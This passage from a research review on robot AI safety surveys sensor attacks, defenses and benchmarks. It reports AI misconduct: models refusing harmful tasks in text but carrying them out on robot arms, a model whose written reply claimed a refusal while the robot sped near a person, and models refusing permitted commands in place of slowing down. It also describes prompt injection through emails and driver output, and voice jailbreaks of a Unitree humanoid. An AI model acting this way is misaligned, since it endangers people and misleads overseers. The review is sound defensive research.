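| ListenVLA | 0.062 | 66.25% |

Because only the sound differed, any change in a model's planned movements must come from it. ManiWAV, an earlier model with sound input, reacted almost as strongly as ListenVLA but completed far fewer tasks. The models receive different amounts of audio, so the sizes of the changes are not strictly comparable, but the results still show that a model can react to a sound without reacting correctly.

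A success rate alone can also be misleading, because a robot can succeed without using the sense being tested. In the simulated task of waiting for a delayed alarm, GR00T succeeded in 70% of trials even though it could not hear the alarm, perhaps because it had learned from the demonstrations roughly how long to wait.

The 48 moments came from the training demonstrations, so the models might react differently to unfamiliar sounds. The test also does not show whether a changed movement was safer, or what a model would do if a sound conflicted with its camera images.

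### Do more senses make a robot safer?

A robot with several senses may be able to use one to correct another. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used recordings from Waymo cars to compare models that fuse camera and lidar data with models that use only one of the two. On undisturbed data, the two fused models scored 0.361 and 0.350, while the camera-only model scored 0.322 and the lidar-only model 0.238. The fused models were usually also more accurate when an attack affected one of their sensors.

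For robot arms, the most direct evidence comes from the defense in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026). It uses the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then estimates the arm's location as represented in the model's internal visual features. If the two locations are too far apart, it flags the frame and masks the parts of the image that seem responsible.

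The check flagged 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. On a real arm, OpenVLA completed 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 when attacked with an image patch, and 16 when the defense was added. The defense flagged the attack in all 20 trials.

Joint readings were most useful when the false image looked natural, as in an attack that added a second robot arm to the picture. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, four of the five image-only detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.53 against this attack for OpenVLA, and the fifth scored 0.78. The check using joint readings scored 0.97. Against conspicuous patches designed for π0, the best image-only detector did as well as the check using joint readings or slightly better.

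At ten frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1.7% would produce about 600 false alarms an hour, probably in clusters. A robot that halted at every flag would hardly be usable, but false alarms do little harm in this design because a flagged frame only leads to masking. Without an attack, the success rate stayed within three points of its usual level.

Attackers may also adapt to the check. When the team designed patches to evade it, the ones that succeeded lost most of their effect on the robot. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one type of attack on one group of tasks. The check also does not cover attacks that change the model's perception of an object but not of the arm.

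The defense relies on accurate joint readings. A false joint angle would make the arm's expected position wrong, and the software might then mask the part of the image that shows the real arm. The check can also detect a camera that has shifted by a few degrees. A mismatch could therefore come from a manipulated image, a shifted camera or a faulty joint sensor, and the check alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

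If the camera and joint readings are both wrong but agree, the check finds no mismatch. How often both are wrong depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each input is wrong at one moment in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at one moment in a million. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, such as a collision that affects both sensors, both are wrong at about one moment in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Comparing touch with joint measurements carries the same risk. The language models that apparently took two false spoken warnings as corroboration may also have wrongly treated the warnings as independent.

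An extra sensor also gives no protection if the model doesn't use its data. MVXNet had correct, current camera images throughout the lidar-delay test, but its car score still fell sharply. Relying on an extra sense carries its own risk, as the false touch readings in *TacInno* showed.

Making one input more robust can weaken another. Wang, Wu and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples. Training one fused model on attacked images made it much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. They first posted this finding in 2020, although *Safety in Embodied AI* dates it to 2022.

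The same training also cut the model's score on undisturbed data from 0.361 to 0.200, so part of that vulnerability was a general loss of accuracy. Training on lidar attacks usually reduced camera robustness less, and one version lost almost none, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training on attacks against both sensors lessened the trade-off but improved robustness only slightly.

### What a certified bound promises

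*MMCert* provides a certified defense for models with several inputs. Such a defense comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, whereas detection rates are measured only on the attacks that a team tried.

The method takes a small random sample of each input, has the model classify it, and repeats this 100 times. The most common answer wins. If an attacker has changed only a few elements of the inputs, many samples will contain none of them. Let *u* be the share of all possible samples without a changed element. The attacker can affect at most 1 − *u* of the votes, and each affected vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. The winning answer is therefore safe if its lead is at least

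2(1 − *u*).

One test used video recordings of people expressing emotions. Each recording had 108 images and 79,380 audio elements, and each sample kept 5 of the images and 1,000 of the audio elements. If an attacker changes eight images and eight audio elements, *u* is about 61%, so the winning answer needs a lead of 78 percentage points. For more than 40% of the recordings, the winning answer was correct and had a large enough lead.

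With ten changes to each input, *u* is about 54% and the required lead is 93 points. Even 100 unanimous votes cannot establish a lead that large at the 99.9% confidence the team required, so the guarantee covered none of the recordings. The method could not rule out that ten changes would fool the model, but this does not show that they would.

Within its limit, the guarantee holds however extreme the changed values are, even if the attacker knows the model completely and coordinates the changes to both inputs. But the limit can be physically tiny. Eight audio elements are about 0.01% of the soundtrack, or less than a millisecond of a clip a few seconds long. Any audible word would change far more. Ordinary faults can also fall outside the guarantee, because a late lidar frame or a muffled microphone can change almost every element.

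The guarantee also covers only a classification, so a robot could still act dangerously if the stable answer is wrong, or even if it is correct. The method would be hard to apply to joint readings, because an arm with seven joint angles has few elements to leave out. CertVLA, another 2026 defense, certifies robot models, but against physical attacks on what the camera sees, and it must run the model several times for each decision.

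### Pairs of senses tested so far

The table lists the pairs that came up in the studies of driving, robot models and individual sensors. It includes written instructions, although they are not a sense, because so many robot tests use them.

| Pair | What the testers changed | Study | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Both inputs, each one alone, and their timing | Cao and colleagues; Shahriar and colleagues; Wang, Wu and colleagues | Detection, tracking and simulated collisions |
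| Camera and depth image | Limited changes to both, covered by a guarantee | *MMCert* | Accuracy in identifying clear road |
| Camera and written instruction | Both inputs and each one alone | Yan and colleagues | Task failure |
| Camera and microphone | Sound only | Fan and colleagues | Planned movements |
| Camera and motion sensor | Motion sensor only | *Banshee* | Tracking of the wrong target |
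| Camera and joints | Camera only | *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* | Attack detection and task success |
| Camera and touch | Touch only | *TacInno* | Task success |
| Touch and joints | Nothing; the team proposed a check but did not test it | *PhantomTac* | None |
| Camera and gas | Real hazards, without false readings | *PREVENT* | Whether the robot halted |
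| Touch and sound | None found | None found | None |
| Gas with sound, touch or joints | None found | None found | None |

One experiment used a false touch reading, and none used a false gas reading. No study in the table falsified either together with another sense. Robots that combine touch with other senses exist, so a lack of them does not explain the gap for touch. *See, Hear, and Feel* (2022), cited by Fan and colleagues, describes a system that used vision, contact sound and touch to pack objects tightly and to pour.

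Results from camera and lidar are a poor substitute for tests of touch and gas sensing, because those two sensors often observe the same object from a similar position. A robot's hand may hide the surface its fingertip is touching, so the camera may be unable to check a touch reading when the robot most depends on it. Carbon monoxide is invisible and silent, so a household robot's camera, microphone, fingertips and joints could not check a gas reading.

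## Evidence from physical robots, incidents and standards

Most experiments on sound, touch and body sense used simulators or isolated sensors, so their value depends partly on whether the results hold on whole robots. The most direct comparison so far is *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models refuse dangerous requests. It gave the same models the same tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot.

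### Refusals in text, in simulation and on a real robot

RoboHarm, the benchmark in this October 2026 study, has five tasks: stabbing a doll, heating a pressurized can, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a battery pack into water, and mixing two cleaning products that react dangerously. Most of the instructions sound harmless until the model recognizes the objects. In the text version, a user names the objects and asks for directions. In the main robot versions, the model receives camera images and outputs either gripper positions or joint angles.

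| What the model did | Models | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a user directions in text | 7 | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text, as if controlling a robot | 7 | 84% |
| Wrote a control program without images, in simulation | 7 | 25% |
| Ordered gripper positions, in simulation | 7 | 19% |
| Ordered gripper positions, on the real robot | 6 | 18% of 612 trials |
| Ordered joint angles, in simulation | 3 | 31% |
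| Ordered joint angles, on the real robot | 3 | 41% of 252 trials |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of them, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials on the real robot. The other four models with gripper control (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) together refused about 64% of the time in text and about 27% on the robot.

The drop occurred even when models had the same information about the objects. Models that planned in text refused the tasks with the can, the screwdriver and the battery pack 82% of the time. Models that were given the same list of objects while controlling the simulated gripper never refused those tasks. On the real robot, some models failed to recognize an object, and both Sol models described the doll as a bag. Others recognized the danger signs and continued. Claude Fable 5.1 read both warning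 labels in 21 of its 22 gripper trials with the cleaning products, and tried to mix the products in 18 of those 21.

A robot that agrees to heat the can may still fail to pick it up, so a failure to refuse does not necessarily lead to an injury. Each task also had only one wording, and each model had roughly 20 trials per task with a real gripper.

The simulator predicted the real refusal rates well, especially for gripper control. However, 202 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came before it moved, so they depended mostly on the opening images and little on friction, contact or sensor noise. The close match is therefore weak evidence that simulated errors in touch or joint sensing would carry over to the real robot equally well.

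Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm at the start of a task and rarely afterwards. If so, a model might miss a danger that first appears as a sound, a force or a gas reading halfway through. RoboHarm did not test this, because its inputs were images and text. Its results show that a model can refuse a request through one interface but not through another, which does not establish that the other senses are unsafe.

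In November, a second study, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), tested three models that controlled a simulated arm through ordinary programming tools. No model refused any of the 36 tasks. The attack success rate, which here includes accidents from harmless requests, ranged from 72% to 94% depending on the model and its settings. In the remaining trials, the models tried and failed.

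In 11 of those tasks, an attacker had planted an instruction in something the agent had to read, such as an email or the text output of the robot's driver software. In each setting, nine or ten of these 11 attacks succeeded. The driver output is relevant to body sense because joint readings can reach a model by the same route, but the planted text contained commands, not false readings. Some successes involved no movement, because the team counted an attack on the robot's settings as successful once the agent saved the change. The team ran five tasks on a real arm, once each, which is too few to estimate a rate.

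### Safety rules and spoken commands

Bajrami and colleagues designed their September 2026 benchmark for a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. But its main results come from scripted text and simulated readings, so they measure how language models apply safety rules, not how well a robot understands speech.

The benchmark scores both rule violations and over-compliance, which means restricting the robot more than the rules require. One rule caps the robot's speed at 30% when a person is within a meter. If someone orders a faster movement, the robot should slow down instead of refusing. Each session tested this 17 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules in its five sessions with full conversation history, but it slowed down correctly in an average of 1.8 of the 17 cases and refused to move in the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 never slowed down in three sessions and did so 13 to 15 times in the other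 two.

In one logged turn, GPT-4o-mini's written reply reported a refusal while the robot moved at 50% speed with a person 0.6 meters away. A check of the written replies alone would have missed the violation.

Sensor error caused 3 of the cloud models' 61 violations, in which the distance reading was acceptable but the person was too close. The simulated readings had noise of plus or minus 10 centimeters, and the models applied each limit as an exact cutoff. Halting at a reading of 0.6 meters instead of 0.5 would allow for a 10-centimeter error but would also cause more stops.

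A preliminary repeat in a physics simulator gave a similar ranking of models. Claude and Gemini broke no rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke 34 in its five sessions with full history, compared with 19 in the text version. A larger local model, Qwen3-30B, also broke none, but did so by refusing 62% of all commands.

The physical robot also ran Qwen3-30B, and the team tested it once, against one rule. They disconnected the camera during a spoken interaction, and the robot correctly did not move. A model that refuses most commands would often stay still anyway, so this test is weak evidence that the robot was following the camera rule.

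In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich tested spoken stops on a smaller machine, a low-cost arm mounted beside a wheelchair tray. They gave "stop" its own detector on a local computer, so the command bypasses both the network and the language model. The arm halted on all 20 stop commands. The median delay from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 milliseconds, compared with several seconds per command for the cloud models in the humanoid benchmark. An arm moving at a quarter of a meter per second would travel about 5 centimeters in 210 milliseconds, plus the distance it covers while the person is speaking.

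With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Lab members ran the tests with trained routines on a fixed tray, saying "stop" as the arm approached its target. The paper reports no trials with background noise and no rate of false stops. Xiao and Cossovich plan a study with wheelchair users, some of whom may be unable to push the arm away if the detector misses a word.

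Ordinary requests pass through more checks. The language model turns the recording into a structured request, and fixed software checks that the target is visible and that speed and reach are within limits. The software then sends the movement model one of the instructions that model was trained on, so free-form speech never reaches it. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. None of the listed checks covers contact force, which the paper leaves to lower-level protections such as collision detection.

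### Public demonstrations and reported harm

In December 2025, three security researchers showed at a congress in Hamburg how they had taken over a Unitree G1, as heise's *39C3* reported. The robot used a language model to interpret voice commands, and carefully chosen sentences made the model run system commands with full administrator rights. The organizers' abstract, CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes the sentence as spoken or typed, so the microphone was only one way in. The underlying weakness was the model's extensive authority over the robot's computer. More accurate speech recognition would not have helped, because it would still have passed the malicious sentences to the model.

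The team also took control by radio, without any speech. In a separate demonstration with altered software, the robot punched a test dummy when it received a codeword. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes similar demonstrations at GEEKCon in Shanghai, where compromised robots spread the attack to others. These demonstrations show that attackers can take over commercial robots, but not how often such attacks succeed.

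Reports of actual harm contain less technical detail. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) reports seeing a researcher take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and make it rush forward swinging its fist. Qiao does not say that the researcher used his voice. The article also mentions a foot injury from an out-of-control robot at an unnamed company, and a four-legged robot that slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. It gives no cause for either event. A bad sensor reading, a software error and an operator's mistake are all possible.

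Public incident records can include warnings as well as injuries. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) summarizes a former engineer's claim that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. The allegation concerns how much force the robots can exert, not errors in how they measure it. OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) mentions microphones as a privacy risk and reports no actual harm.

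A wrong sensor reading may never enter such a record, even when it causes an injury. News reports usually describe what a robot did, and few journalists have access to its sensor logs. The logs can also be wrong, because a fingertip sensor that reads too low records too low a force. To detect the error, investigators would need a second measurement that the robot had stored, such as the effort of the gripper's motor. Similarly, when a speech recognizer drops a "not", the word is missing from the transcript too.

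Minor failures are even less likely to be recorded, since few owners would report a broken cup or a needless stop. *Safety in Embodied AI* calls for standardized incident reporting, logging and post-incident analysis. Figure has promised quarterly safety reports that include a list of failures, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. Such a list would be most useful for research on robot senses if it included the input involved in each failure and whether anyone had checked the reading independently.

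### Standards for force, stopping and AI

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for manufacturers, whose current edition dates from February 2025, and another for companies that install robots in workplaces. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, covers monitored stops, guiding the robot by hand, keeping a safe distance, and limiting power and force. According to Feng and colleagues, it also tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

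The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*), although ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current. The revision also added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, according to The Robot Report.

These documents are of limited use for a humanoid in a kitchen. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, and the scope of the new ISO 10218-1, as ISO (2025) describes it, seems to leave out service robots and consumer products. A manufacturer can use the force limits as guidance but has to look elsewhere for binding rules. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively balance, is also for industrial machines, and it was still in development when Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* described it.

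The ISO/IEC (2024) technical report on AI, TR 5469, discusses three situations: AI as part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A force limit that works independently of the robot's model is a conventional safety function. If a learned model classifies touch readings as dangerous enough to stop the robot, the model is part of the safety function and needs its own safety evidence. The report describes methods and risks but does not set requirements. A related specification, TS 22440, is still in preparation, and ISO/IEC closed voting on a draft of its third part in April 2026.

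### Certifying a sensor and testing a model

Certifying a force sensor can establish how accurately it measures under stated conditions and whether the system detects its failures, but not whether a learned model uses the measurements properly. The models in the *TacInno* experiments that made little use of touch would not use it more if the sensor were certified.

Conversely, a model can behave well in tests while relying on a sensor that nobody has certified. Google DeepMind's robot models can stop work when a person approaches, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, makes the same distinction about ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer Google DeepMind test. A good score is evidence of how the model behaves under test conditions and does not certify the whole robot.

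The humanoid benchmark shows why both kinds of evidence matter. Two of its safety rules compare the camera's distance reading with a limit, although the camera is not safety-rated. Bajrami and colleagues write that no safety rule depends on the camera's accuracy because the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. But if the camera stayed connected and reported 1.2 meters when a person was 0.4 meters away, neither of the two rules would slow or stop the robot, and the disconnection rule would not apply.

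Independent assessors can also examine how a company develops its hardware and software. NVIDIA reports that the testing organizations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed that its robotics safety system complies with functional-safety standards. This is useful evidence about the components and the engineering process, but a manufacturer that builds a robot with those components still has to test how its own control model responds to a false sensor reading.

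### What Google DeepMind's model cards report

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released two model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, limits and testing. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* covers a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* covers a model that plans tasks and talks to people, while other software controls the robot's movements.

| Input | Model that accepts it | Separate safety result for this input in the cards |
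|---|---|---|
| Text | Both | None |
| Images | Both | None |
| Video | ER 2 | None |
| Audio | ER 2 | None |
| Joint readings and other proprioception | On-Device 2 | None |
| Touch | Neither lists it | None |
| Gas | Neither lists it | None |

For On-Device 2, the company red-teamed the model on specific robots and tracked collision rates, motion quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions. Many academic benchmarks lack such measurements of physical behavior. The card does not state whether the testers falsified joint readings, and a low collision rate with accurate readings would not predict the rate with false ones.

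The model card for ER 2 refers readers to the release post and a separate technical report for detailed safety results. The post, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), reports improvements in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work once the area was clear. Because ER 2 accepts audio directly, the experiments on children's voices and false spoken alarms are relevant to it, but a test with nearby people does not show how it would respond to such audio.

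The card also tells users not to use ER 2 for safety-critical work. This includes work where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which, read literally, could cover a good deal of housework.

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic at the same time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews such benchmarks, ASIMOV-Agentic covers decisions about a robot's payload and reach but lacks timed faults and changing disturbances. A timed fault could be a microphone that fails halfway through a command or a joint sensor that sticks during a lift.

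Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 card recommends supplementing the movement model with a reasoning model to judge whether an action is sensible, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms. This follows the layered approach in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which also announced work on automated red-teaming. But the *LIBERO-RIG* follow-up showed that the lower layers need accurate readings too. Whoever assembles the robot therefore has to test the low-level controllers with false joint and force readings, even if the model above them has passed its safety tests.
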